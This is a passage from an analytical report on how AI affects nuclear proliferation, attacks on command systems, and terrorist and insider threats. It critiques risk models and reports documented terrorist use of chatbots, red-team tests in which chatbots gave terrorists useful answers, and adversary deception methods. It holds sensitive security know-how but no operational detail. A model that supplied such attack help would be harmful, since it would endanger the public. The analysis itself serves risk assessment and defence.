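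Allison and Herzog support the premise that expertise is scarce by pointing to skills that were once largely confined to advanced nuclear states, such as high-performance simulation, precision manufacturing and specialised nuclear engineering. A government that had dismissed a bomb as too difficult might reconsider if these skills became easy to obtain. However, they count about ten technologically advanced members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that understand every stage of producing nuclear fuel and have not built weapons. Something other than a lack of expertise must be holding those states back. States that do lack expertise, as Libya did, tend to lack industry and organisation as well.

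The premise is most plausible for governments between these extremes, which have working institutions and some nuclear industry but are short of particular specialists. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) similarly argues that AI could eventually help technically advanced proliferators past bottlenecks, and warns against concentrating on the "bomb in a cave", in which a weak state or a terrorist group uses AI to overcome every material barrier. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeats the warning about bottlenecks. Both articles cite Allison and Herzog for that warning, and Herzog is an author of all three works, so they are better read as one line of research than as independent confirmation.

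The case for substitution rests on the breadth of current models. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build an AI that is good at mathematics, coding and science in general, though not to build one for designing weapons, and some of that general ability carries over to weapons work. Allison and Herzog expect such models to guide less experienced staff through technical work and to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. They acknowledge that the models' expertise is often narrow, and that even the best models need human review on complex tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

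Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, objects that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Weak institutions and a lack of practical skills slowed proliferators that had acquired advanced hardware, and he expects similar trouble with newer technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have skilled users. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations.

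The comparison with drones is weak because a drone racer who joins the army still flies drones, while using a chatbot well at work teaches someone very little about running a weapon programme. Hymans's account also suggests that better technical advice, whether from a person or a model, will not help much if a ruler ignores or punishes engineers who report bad news. AI could still help if it let a programme manage with fewer people, since a smaller team is easier to run, but nobody has shown that it can do this for nuclear work.

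The third premise combines speed and concealment. AI shortens a programme only if it shortens the slowest part. If producing material takes eight years and design takes two, and both proceed in parallel, halving the design time does not bring the weapon forward. AI that improved enrichment would matter much more. Several interviewees told Shaw and colleagues that this seriously concerned them, particularly if proliferators combined AI with advanced manufacturing to build small, inconspicuous plants. They did not describe a case in which this has happened.

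The argument that AI could help a state conceal a weapon programme is stronger. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories, so monitoring has concentrated on the production of fissile material. Better simulation could replace some tests that outsiders might notice, and advanced manufacturing could reduce the need for imports that export controls are meant to catch.

But AI also helps investigators. In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US non-profit, used machine learning to search public trade data for illicit nuclear commerce. Shaw and colleagues report that the method found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work and saved analysts hundreds of hours. It produced 50 new leads for further investigation from more than 4 million records. The result shows that a proliferator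 cannot count on its purchases going unnoticed among millions of others, though it does not show how many of the 50 leads involved wrongdoing.

Proliferators disguise their facilities, which makes them hard for software to recognise in satellite images. Inspectorates adopt new tools slowly, because they have to validate them and member states may object on grounds of sovereignty or commercial secrecy. The largest improvements in detection have tended to follow failures. Governments gave inspectors broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and developed new ways of combining trade and shipping data after the exposure of Khan's network. The effect of AI on concealment therefore depends on whether proliferators or inspectors adopt it sooner.

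### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race. P(t) is the strength of proliferation-enabling technology in year t, including AI, advanced manufacturing and simulation software. D(t) is the strength of detection-enhancing technology, such as satellites, sensors and trade analysis. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the gap between them:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

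A positive index means the proliferator has the advantage. Allison and Herzog think experts agree that detection is currently ahead, so they set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, which gives an index of −30. The points have no physical unit.

P then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents the limits that physics and material impose on even the best technology. D rises in steps, in line with the history of reforms after crises. In the ordinary case, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. With a "moonshot" of early investment in detection, it gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

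The index determines the chance that others detect a secret programme. With ordinary detectors, that chance is about 98 per cent when detection is ten points ahead and about 12 per cent when it is ten points behind. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, because informants or luck could always expose a programme.

The last input is how often states start secret weapon programmes. Allison and Herzog assume a worldwide rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years, because they give each of the ten or so capable NPT states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any year. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06. The count excludes any programmes that were never discovered, so the true rate could be higher.

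They multiply the rate of attempts, λ(t), by the chance of escaping detection and add up the result over ten years:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection at t)] dt

R(10) is the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R(10)), so an R(10) of 0.40 means a 33 per cent chance.

The six basic scenarios combine three speeds of enabling technology with the two paths for detection. In "Limited AI", models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", progress continues at its 2023 to 2025 pace. In "Transformative AI", capability doubles much faster, at a rate that some measures have shown. Allison and Herzog then run all six again with "opportunism", in which states start secret programmes at up to four times the original rate once the index strongly favours them. The table gives R(10) for each combination.

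| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunism | Moonshot, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The worst case combines Transformative AI with opportunism and ordinary detection, and gives a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected programme. The moonshot lowers this to 59 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if enabling technology grows moderately. If it grows very fast, they think governments would gain more by restricting the technology or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

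The number of years in which proliferators lead explains most of these results. In the model, the chance of detection changes so sharply around an index of zero that there is hardly any risk while detectors are ahead. Each year that proliferators lead adds about 0.045 undetected attempts, which is 0.05 attempts multiplied by a 90 per cent chance of escape. Without opportunism, R(10) is therefore roughly 0.045 times the number of years in which they lead. They lead for about 3.7 years under Limited AI, 5.6 under Disruptive AI and 8.9 under Transformative AI, which gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40.

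R(10) therefore cannot exceed 0.45 without opportunism, however powerful AI becomes. The study's most alarming figure, 1.44, depends mainly on the political assumption that states would respond to their advantage by starting up to four times as many programmes. Allison and Herzog say that they chose these settings for plausibility and had no precedent to base them on.

The moonshot results are also sensitive to timing. Under Transformative AI, proliferators overtake ordinary detectors after about 13 months, and the moonshot delays this by only four months. Under Limited AI, the moonshot keeps detectors ahead for the whole decade, but their lead shrinks to about two points by the end. Without another upgrade, they would lose it about four months later, so the near-zero risk depends partly on the ten-year cutoff.

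Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve R(10) in the fastest scenarios, but this does not follow from their own equations. In their formula, the change lowers the chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 per cent at most, which reduces R(10) by about 6 per cent. Their advice to raise the minimum may still be sensible, but the benefit is much smaller than they say.

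Two larger simplifications affect the conclusions about AI that the study can support. The Transformative scenario takes the seven-month doubling time, which describes how quickly AI models improve at certain tasks, and applies it to a state's whole ability to hide a weapon programme. An AI model that becomes twice as good at coding doesn't make an enrichment plant half as visible. The study's model also counts undetected attempts without allowing for those that fail on their own, so an undetected programme that was badly managed and never produced a weapon would count the same as one that succeeded.

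Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction. It is useful for that purpose because it shows why upgrading detection two years earlier can matter more than doubling the size of the upgrade, and because anyone who disagrees has to say which assumption they would change. It cannot be used to put a specific probability on AI leading to a tenth nuclear-armed state.

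### AI-assisted weapons research in nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states already have powerful computers and decades of test data, so a commercial chatbot would add little. But Shaw, Herzog and Potter think purpose-built AI might help these states design more sophisticated warheads. Such a system would probably train on classified data, so the government would own it and outsiders could not test it.

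Several of these states no longer conduct explosive nuclear tests and rely on simulation to judge whether their weapons work. One interviewee told Shaw and colleagues that the United States could go further and digitise its whole weapons complex, with detailed virtual copies of production lines to help engineers run them better. Another argued that the ability to produce weapons quickly and cheaply might persuade adversaries to negotiate. Adversaries might equally respond by building more weapons of their own. A virtual copy of a nuclear stockpile would also be a very valuable target for spies.

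This kind of uplift would affect the size and quality of existing arsenals over years, but it does not create a new nuclear state or give a weapon to anyone who had none. An evaluation of whether a public model helps a novice understand nuclear physics would not detect these effects.

### Interference with command and warning systems

The other concern about nuclear-armed states is that one might use AI against a rival's arsenal or the people who operate it. Shaw and colleagues focus mostly on this. One of their interviewees said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." An attacker who cannot get into a secure launch network may still be able to influence what its users believe.

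In the United States the president alone can authorise nuclear use, so interviewees saw the president's sources of information as a target. An adversary could spread false reports through social and traditional media, imitate a trusted adviser's voice or face, corrupt the data that analysts rely on, or disable selected sensors. Such a campaign could provoke a mistaken launch, hide a real attack, or make the president doubt whether US forces were ready or loyal. A president with those doubts might act too early, for fear of losing the ability to respond, or fail to act at all.

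Deception on this scale would not be new for a major power. One interviewee said China and Russia had already shown they could combine cyber operations with other forms of attack, and could create weaknesses in an opponent's networks as well as exploit existing ones. AI would mainly reduce the labour involved. A human intelligence officer can maintain a convincing false identity with only a few targets at a time, whereas software could do so with thousands.

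Nuclear forces depend on large numbers of staff, whose phones, apps and online accounts leave data that companies sell and hackers steal. Shaw and colleagues describe how an adversary could use this data to sort staff into groups and send each group messages meant to deceive, distract or intimidate its members. One interviewee imagined a campaign that an attacker would prepare over years and then activate, reducing a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. Security vetting looks for people who are already unreliable or open to blackmail, so it offers less protection against a campaign aimed at thousands of reliable staff.

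More direct attacks on computer networks may also become easier. Herzog and colleagues note that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Keeping covert control of a nuclear command system is much harder than finding a flaw in ordinary software, and the IST paper described it as very difficult even for states. Supporting systems, such as suppliers, commercial satellites and staff phones, are probably easier targets.

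AI could also help a state find its rival's weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, continuous AI tracking of missiles, submarines and aircraft could make a government doubt that its forces would survive an attack. It might then build more weapons, or be tempted to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if the tracking worked poorly, as long as the government believed it worked.

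Recent wars have shown that non-nuclear weapons can reach nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones launched from trucks to strike five Russian air bases, and reportedly damaged or destroyed bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, but gives no details. Kimball warns that attacks of this kind with AI-enabled targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation. Neither Russia nor Pakistan retaliated with nuclear weapons, which fits research finding that states are slow to escalate. However, two cases are too few to show that a state would be as restrained if it thought an attack threatened its whole arsenal.

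Defenders can also use AI. Interviewees expected that systems combining many sensors would give earlier and more reliable warning of a real attack. One proposal would have several independent models vote, so that an error in one could not cause an alarm. Another proposal was to plant fictitious missile officers in commercial databases and watch for anyone who tried to contact them. Since no large nuclear attack has taken place, developers would have to train warning systems partly on artificial data, and one interviewee urged great care in checking it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, however, expects that inserting false data into an opponent's systems will become easier than detecting it.

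It is difficult to say how much of this danger comes from AI. Shaw and colleagues asked their interviewees about AI together with other new technologies, including cheap satellites, drones and the trade in personal data. In January 2023, 89 Russian soldiers died after phones on ordinary mobile networks, rather than AI, revealed their position to Ukrainian forces. A fair estimate of AI's uplift would compare a state that had all these technologies and AI with one that had the same technologies without AI, but nobody has published such a comparison.

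Governments have agreed on little that would restrain this kind of interference. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed references to AI from their draft text and failed to agree a final document. The most widely supported principle is that a human must always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine launching a weapon on its own but does not protect the human from an adversary's false information.

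## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

A state can build plants to make its own nuclear material, but a terrorist group would have to steal it, buy it or persuade a government to hand it over. Few groups have tried. The two best-documented cases are al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and there is no public evidence that either obtained enough weapon-usable material for a bomb.

### Why few groups have wanted a nuclear weapon

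In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, observed that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. He was describing groups that use violence to win something, such as a separate state or the release of prisoners. These groups depend on sympathisers for money, shelter and recruits. A nuclear explosion that killed tens of thousands of people would drive most of those sympathisers away.

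In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Basque separatist group ETA repeatedly bombed the Lemóniz nuclear power plant, near Bilbao, and killed several people who worked on it. The plant had not begun operating, and ETA wanted to stop it from opening, as did a popular local campaign. A release of radiation would have harmed the people ETA claimed to represent.

Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian extend this reasoning to more violent groups in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want a biological attack to reach. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because a disease can spread back to the attacker's own side, while most of the damage from a nuclear explosion stays in the city where it happens.

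Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and nihilists who want mass death or the end of the world, because these groups have no constituency whose support they could lose. The FBI now has a category of "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and a wish for it to collapse.

Al-Qaeda falls between these types. It has political aims and supporters but has also tried to kill as many people as possible. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published a religious opinion that permitted using weapons of mass destruction against the United States. Militants who seek such an opinion still care what other believers think, but in this case a cleric was willing to give one.

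Groups that would accept mass casualties also have practical reasons to use simpler methods. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A new method may fail, waste scarce money and expose the group to the police. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) finds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

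These reasons apply even more strongly to a person acting alone. In 2016 one man with no specialist skill killed 86 people in Nice with a lorry. A nuclear plot would take far longer and would almost certainly need partners, any of whom might talk to the police.

Brandon Russell, who founded the American neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division ("Atomwaffen" is German for "atomic weapons"), was interested in nuclear matters but had nothing close to a nuclear capability. In 2017, police searching his Florida home found explosives and small amounts of radioactive material. After his release from prison, he and one other person plotted to attack Baltimore's electricity grid, for which a court sentenced him to 20 years in 2025.

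### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive, and the sect came to see killing outsiders as part of its mission. By the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, including scientists and engineers, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Japanese police were slow to investigate it because it was a registered religious organisation.

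Aum sought nuclear weapons before it turned to sarin. Its members cultivated officials and scientists in Russia, and a senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, had a notebook that included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the sect bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, partly to look for uranium. There is no evidence that anyone in Russia sold the sect a weapon or weapon-usable material. Natural uranium would have been useless for a bomb without an enrichment industry.

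The sect then concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Its biological attacks killed nobody, and its two main nerve gas attacks killed about 20 people. In a 2005 RAND study of nuclear terrorism, Sara Daly, John Parachini and William Rosenau treat Aum as evidence that a rich group can fail to obtain nuclear weapons even in favourable conditions. Conditions were about as favourable as they have ever been, because Russia's nuclear sites were poorly funded and in some disorder after the Soviet collapse.

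Writers on AI often cite Aum as the kind of group that a capable model could make more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does so for biological weapons. Aum's nuclear effort, however, stopped at an earlier stage, because the sect never had any material to apply expert advice to.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda pursued nuclear weapons for longer than Aum did. In a 1998 interview, Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. He also presented them as a deterrent against the United States, a motive closer to a state's than to Aum's.

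The earliest known attempt took place in Sudan in the early 1990s. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that he had helped arrange a $1.5 million purchase of what the seller described as uranium. He did not know whether the sale went through. Many analysts believe it was a fraud, which is common in this market.

In August 2001 bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, in Afghanistan. Both had spent their careers producing nuclear material, and neither had designed weapons. Within months the US invasion deprived al-Qaeda of its sanctuary. The physicist David Albright, who examined documents that journalists had recovered in Kabul, found strong interest in nuclear weapons but little sign of progress.

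Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on this threat, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons was serious and lasting. He reports that in 2003 its leaders were willing to buy what a seller claimed were Russian nuclear devices if a Pakistani expert first confirmed they were genuine, but there is no record of a purchase.

The size of al-Qaeda's effort is disputed. Glazzard and colleagues say it invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological research but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. The political scientist John Mueller points out that al-Qaeda budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research into such weapons, according to files on a computer found in Kabul. Perhaps its leaders would have paid a great deal for a finished weapon but doubted they could develop one.

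Al-Qaeda lacked expertise. A knowledgeable adviser, human or AI, might have helped it recognise a fraud, but the group would still have needed a seller with real material.

### Whether a group with material could build a device

Neither case shows what would happen if a group did obtain the material. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier concluded in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006) that a capable and well-organised group with enough weapon-usable material could plausibly make at least a crude device.

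Bunn and Wier argue that people overestimate the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb because they compare a terrorist plot with a state programme. Most of the work in the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, went into making the nuclear material, and a group that had stolen its material could skip that stage. States also want weapons that are safe to store, reliable and small enough for a missile, whereas a terrorist group could accept a large, unreliable device. The Nth Country Experiment supports their view on the design work but provides no evidence on construction.

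Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), agreed that a group might succeed but objected to planning only for the most capable group performing at its best. Plotters have to recruit the right people, obtain the material, build the device, transport it and set it off, all without a serious mistake or a leak. Defenders can stop a plot by succeeding at any one of these stages, so Levi reversed the common saying that defenders must succeed every time and terrorists only once. Several imperfect defences can therefore add up to a good one, and the prospect of failure may deter a group from starting.

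Mueller turned the same idea into arithmetic in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome and multiplied the chances of passing each one:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If the group has an even chance of overcoming each barrier, its overall chance of success is about one in a million, falling to about one in 3.5 billion if its chance at each barrier is one in three. Mueller thinks even these odds overstate the terrorists' chances.

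The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends heavily on how many barriers the analyst lists and what chance each one gets.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Overall chance with 10 barriers | Overall chance with 20 barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 |

An analyst who split each of ten barriers into two and still gave every one a 50 per cent chance would lower the estimated chance of success about a thousandfold, even though the plot had not changed. The chances of passing each barrier are also linked. A group disciplined enough to steal material without detection is probably better than average at the later stages too, so each chance has to be estimated for a group that has already passed the earlier barriers. A group that fails at one stage can sometimes try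 again.

Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) allowed for repeated attempts by more than one group. Its illustrative figures gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. None has happened in the twenty years since. If Bunn's rate had held throughout, the chance of no attack in that time would have been about 50 per cent, so the absence of attacks counts only slightly against his estimate. It counts in favour of Mueller's, but it is too little evidence to tell odds of one in a million from one in a thousand.

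The National Academies' 2024 report is closer to Bunn and Wier's view than to Mueller's. It treats a crude device as a real possibility for a group that has the material, so it prioritizes keeping material secure.

Much of the disagreement is about which probability matters. Bunn and Wier estimate what a capable group could do once it has the material, while Mueller estimates the chance that a group would complete the whole process, including stealing the material. A group with the material could have a fair chance of building a nuclear device even if the chance of any group getting that far is very small. An AI developer that tests a model only on questions about construction does not test whether the model could help a group obtain the material, which is the main obstacle.

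### Whether a state would supply the weapon

A government could remove that obstacle by giving a group material or a finished weapon. Fear of this was part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), argue that the fear is largely misplaced. A state would gain from giving a group a weapon or material only if it could attack an enemy anonymously and so escape retaliation. They therefore asked how often investigators identify the people behind terrorist attacks.

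"Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists" used a decade of data and found that investigators usually identified the group behind an attack with many deaths. They did so for 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country. The paper argues that finding the sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. Only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one at the time. A leader who considered giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would therefore have to expect discovery.

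One objection is that the 97 per cent figure comes from conventional attacks. It measures how often investigators identified the group, while the link from the group to its sponsor rests on Lieber and Press's reasoning that there are few suspects. The number of suspects has grown since 2013. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran, which supports several armed groups, has since accumulated a large stock of highly enriched uranium. There are still few suspects, but it is no longer obvious which one to suspect first.

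A leader who expects to lose power may also care little about retaliation. In October 2002 the CIA told the US Senate that Saddam Hussein might help terrorists carry out such an attack if he concluded he could not prevent an invasion. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it was invaded, so the war did not test this prediction.

Lieber and Press's argument also covers only deliberate transfers by a state's leaders. It doesn't apply when a government loses control of its stockpile or an official sells material without permission. Deterrence works on leaders who fear punishment, and in these cases the leaders haven't chosen to transfer anything.

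State sponsors may have similar doubts about sharing AI. CSIS expects them to prefer limited, deniable help, such as propaganda and cyber disruption. A group given an advanced AI system might use it for something its sponsor did not want.

### Theft and sabotage: the 2025 workshops

If no government provides the nuclear material, a group has to get it from a guarded site. In 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and the Frontier Model Forum brought AI developers and nuclear security specialists together to discuss whether AI would make this easier. Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings, in July and October, and several separate consultations. The Forum also mentions in-person workshops.

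The participants discussed which AI capabilities would most help someone planning theft or sabotage, how assessing nuclear risk differs from assessing risk to other infrastructure, and who could best reduce the danger. They limited the discussion to people misusing general-purpose models, including agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own), and left out weaknesses in AI that a plant has installed in its own systems.

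The specialists considered theft and sabotage the two most serious outcomes. Both usually require an attacker to get past several independent layers of security, so the specialists saw gaining access, rather than acquiring knowledge, as the main obstacle.

Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: selecting a target facility, planning and building the necessary skills, and carrying out the attack. The participants generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two phases, where attackers gather and interpret information. They expected it to improve and speed up known kinds of attack rather than create new ones.

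This judgement rests partly on the openness of the civil nuclear industry. Operators publish a great deal about their plants because regulators and the public need to assess them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this openness may have mattered less when people had to request documents and read them one by one. Now that AI models can read them all quickly, governments have a reason to reconsider what they publish. But local residents can use the same documents to check whether a plant is safe, and withholding them would make that harder.

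AI would help less with carrying out an attack. It might support a cyber-attack or help deceive staff, but at the highest-risk facilities an attacker would probably still need to get past the barriers and inside. An attacker could get in by persuading an employee to help, and the participants thought AI might make such approaches more convincing.

Some of the experts doubted that recent models add much to what older software could do. Lackner and Kara leave the matter open, and doubts about 2025 models may not apply to later ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes the ways AI could weaken security as theoretical and preliminary. Neither account reports an experiment comparing people who planned with and without a model. The ranking of the phases is informed opinion about where help would be most useful, not a measurement of how much a model helps.

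Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work to reduce these risks. A developer can add safeguards to a model that it runs itself, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable its safeguards. Good security at a site protects it whichever model an attacker uses.

### Radiological attack

Lackner and Kara's project left out the radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb, although they note that the same concern applies to sites that hold these sources. The sources are much easier to find than weapon-usable material, so a group's main difficulty would be handling them without serious injury and causing enough harm to justify the effort.

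A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows both the danger and its limits. Two men took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was, and people passed pieces of it around. Four people died, and about 250 had measurable contamination. A conventional bomb can easily kill more people, but in Goiânia the authorities also checked more than 100,000 people and demolished several houses.

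Access to a radioactive source has not always led to an attack. The Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul from 2014 to 2017 while two powerful medical sources were in storage there. The group had money and was willing to kill, but Iraqi forces later found the sources undisturbed. The fighters may not have known what they had, or may have feared handling it.

Knowledge is a larger share of the problem in a radiological attack than in an attempt to build a nuclear weapon. An AI model could therefore help a radiological attacker more, even though the likely harm is much smaller. A single "nuclear and radiological" score would hide this difference.

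### How terrorists used AI in documented cases

Evidence that terrorists use AI for more than propaganda became much stronger in 2026. In May, Glazzard and colleagues argued that AI had made some terrorist work more efficient, but that there was little evidence it had significantly increased operational capability. They cited an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists had little practical need for AI.

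In July Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, published a study that challenged this view. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. They said both main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactics and security, and to review missions. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* adds that members attended training sessions on chatbots, reportedly led by people linked to the Islamic State. The German broadcaster DW names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models they used.

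The study is good evidence that an active armed group routinely uses AI in its work. It is weaker evidence that AI made the group more capable, because the interviewees were describing their own past and there was no similar unit without AI for comparison. They used the chatbots for the problems of a conventional insurgency. For example, ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes fighters using AI to work out how to cross defensive trenches.

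Criminal cases elsewhere follow a similar pattern. A charge sheet filed by Indian investigators over the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, cited by CSIS, alleges that a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives. Because he allegedly used both, it is hard to tell what the chatbot added. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that studies extremists' use of technology, made a similar finding about the bombing, according to McElroy (2026), *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. French investigators say that a man arrested in May over an alleged plot in Paris used AI to help plan it. Police in Montreal made a similar allegation about a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

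None of these cases is nuclear. The closest thing to a nuclear reference is a figure of speech from the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, who compared terrorist groups' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear misuse.

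Tests can show what chatbots will answer, but not what terrorists ask them. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,400 requests to 27 chatbots and judged about a third of the answers helpful to terrorists. The topics included nuclear weapons, but the overall figure also covers propaganda, recruitment and ordinary bombs, so it is weak evidence about nuclear uplift. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, describes a test in which US federal investigators posed as ordinary users and tried two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid.

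Forecasts about catastrophic terrorism also tend to focus on non-nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), co-authored by Juelich, makes nine predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that more frequent smaller wars would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism.

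The lack of a public nuclear case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because governments keep some plots secret and developers cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. But the lack of cases fits the longer record, in which few groups wanted a nuclear weapon and those that did could not get the material. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The cases documented so far involving terrorist groups and lone attackers support that advice.

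## Insiders at nuclear sites and AI developers

A terrorist group that wants nuclear material usually has to get into a guarded site, but an insider already has permission to be there. Most of what analysts know about nuclear theft comes from cases where an employee took the material or helped someone else take it.

### The IAEA's definition

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as a person with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a criminal or intentional unauthorised act, or help someone else commit one. Besides a site's own employees, this includes contractors, suppliers, inspectors and emergency crews with occasional authorised access, and people who work on the site's computers remotely.

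Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access to places, equipment, computers or information; authority to carry out certain tasks and perhaps direct other staff; and knowledge of the facility, which can range from slight to expert. A manager at headquarters may seldom visit a plant but can give orders to people who work there. A cleaner may enter many rooms without knowing what the equipment in them does.

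The IAEA also classifies insiders by what they do. An unwitting insider has no wish to cause harm and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them. An insider who helps knowingly is an "insider adversary", who may be passive or active. A passive insider only supplies information and would probably stop if they were likely to be identified. An active insider takes part in the malicious act, with or without violence. The IAEA expects non-violent active insiders to accept some risk that the act will be noticed, but not that they will be identified. They may become violent as circumstances change.

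None of these categories depends on motive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as possible motives, alone or in combination, and notes that an insider can hold a position at any level. A technician can enter the same rooms whether he steals for money or for a foreign government, so an operator can restrict access without guessing why somebody might abuse it. Motive still helps to predict what an insider will do next, because a thief who wants money needs a buyer and an employee acting under threat may be looking for a way out.

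*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) criticised the IAEA's 2008 guide for defining an insider as an "adversary", which implied malice. One of its counterexamples is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into a control computer at Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear plant to draw attention to the need for better security and earn a reward. The IAEA's 2020 guide drops "adversary" from its definition and adds the unwitting insider. It still has no obvious category for a reckless employee who deliberately breaks the rules, believing this is good for the site.

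### Lessons from past cases

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known by 2014. They infer that insiders were also responsible for the remaining thefts, because nobody noticed that the material had been taken. Insiders also account for many known acts of sabotage. A study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

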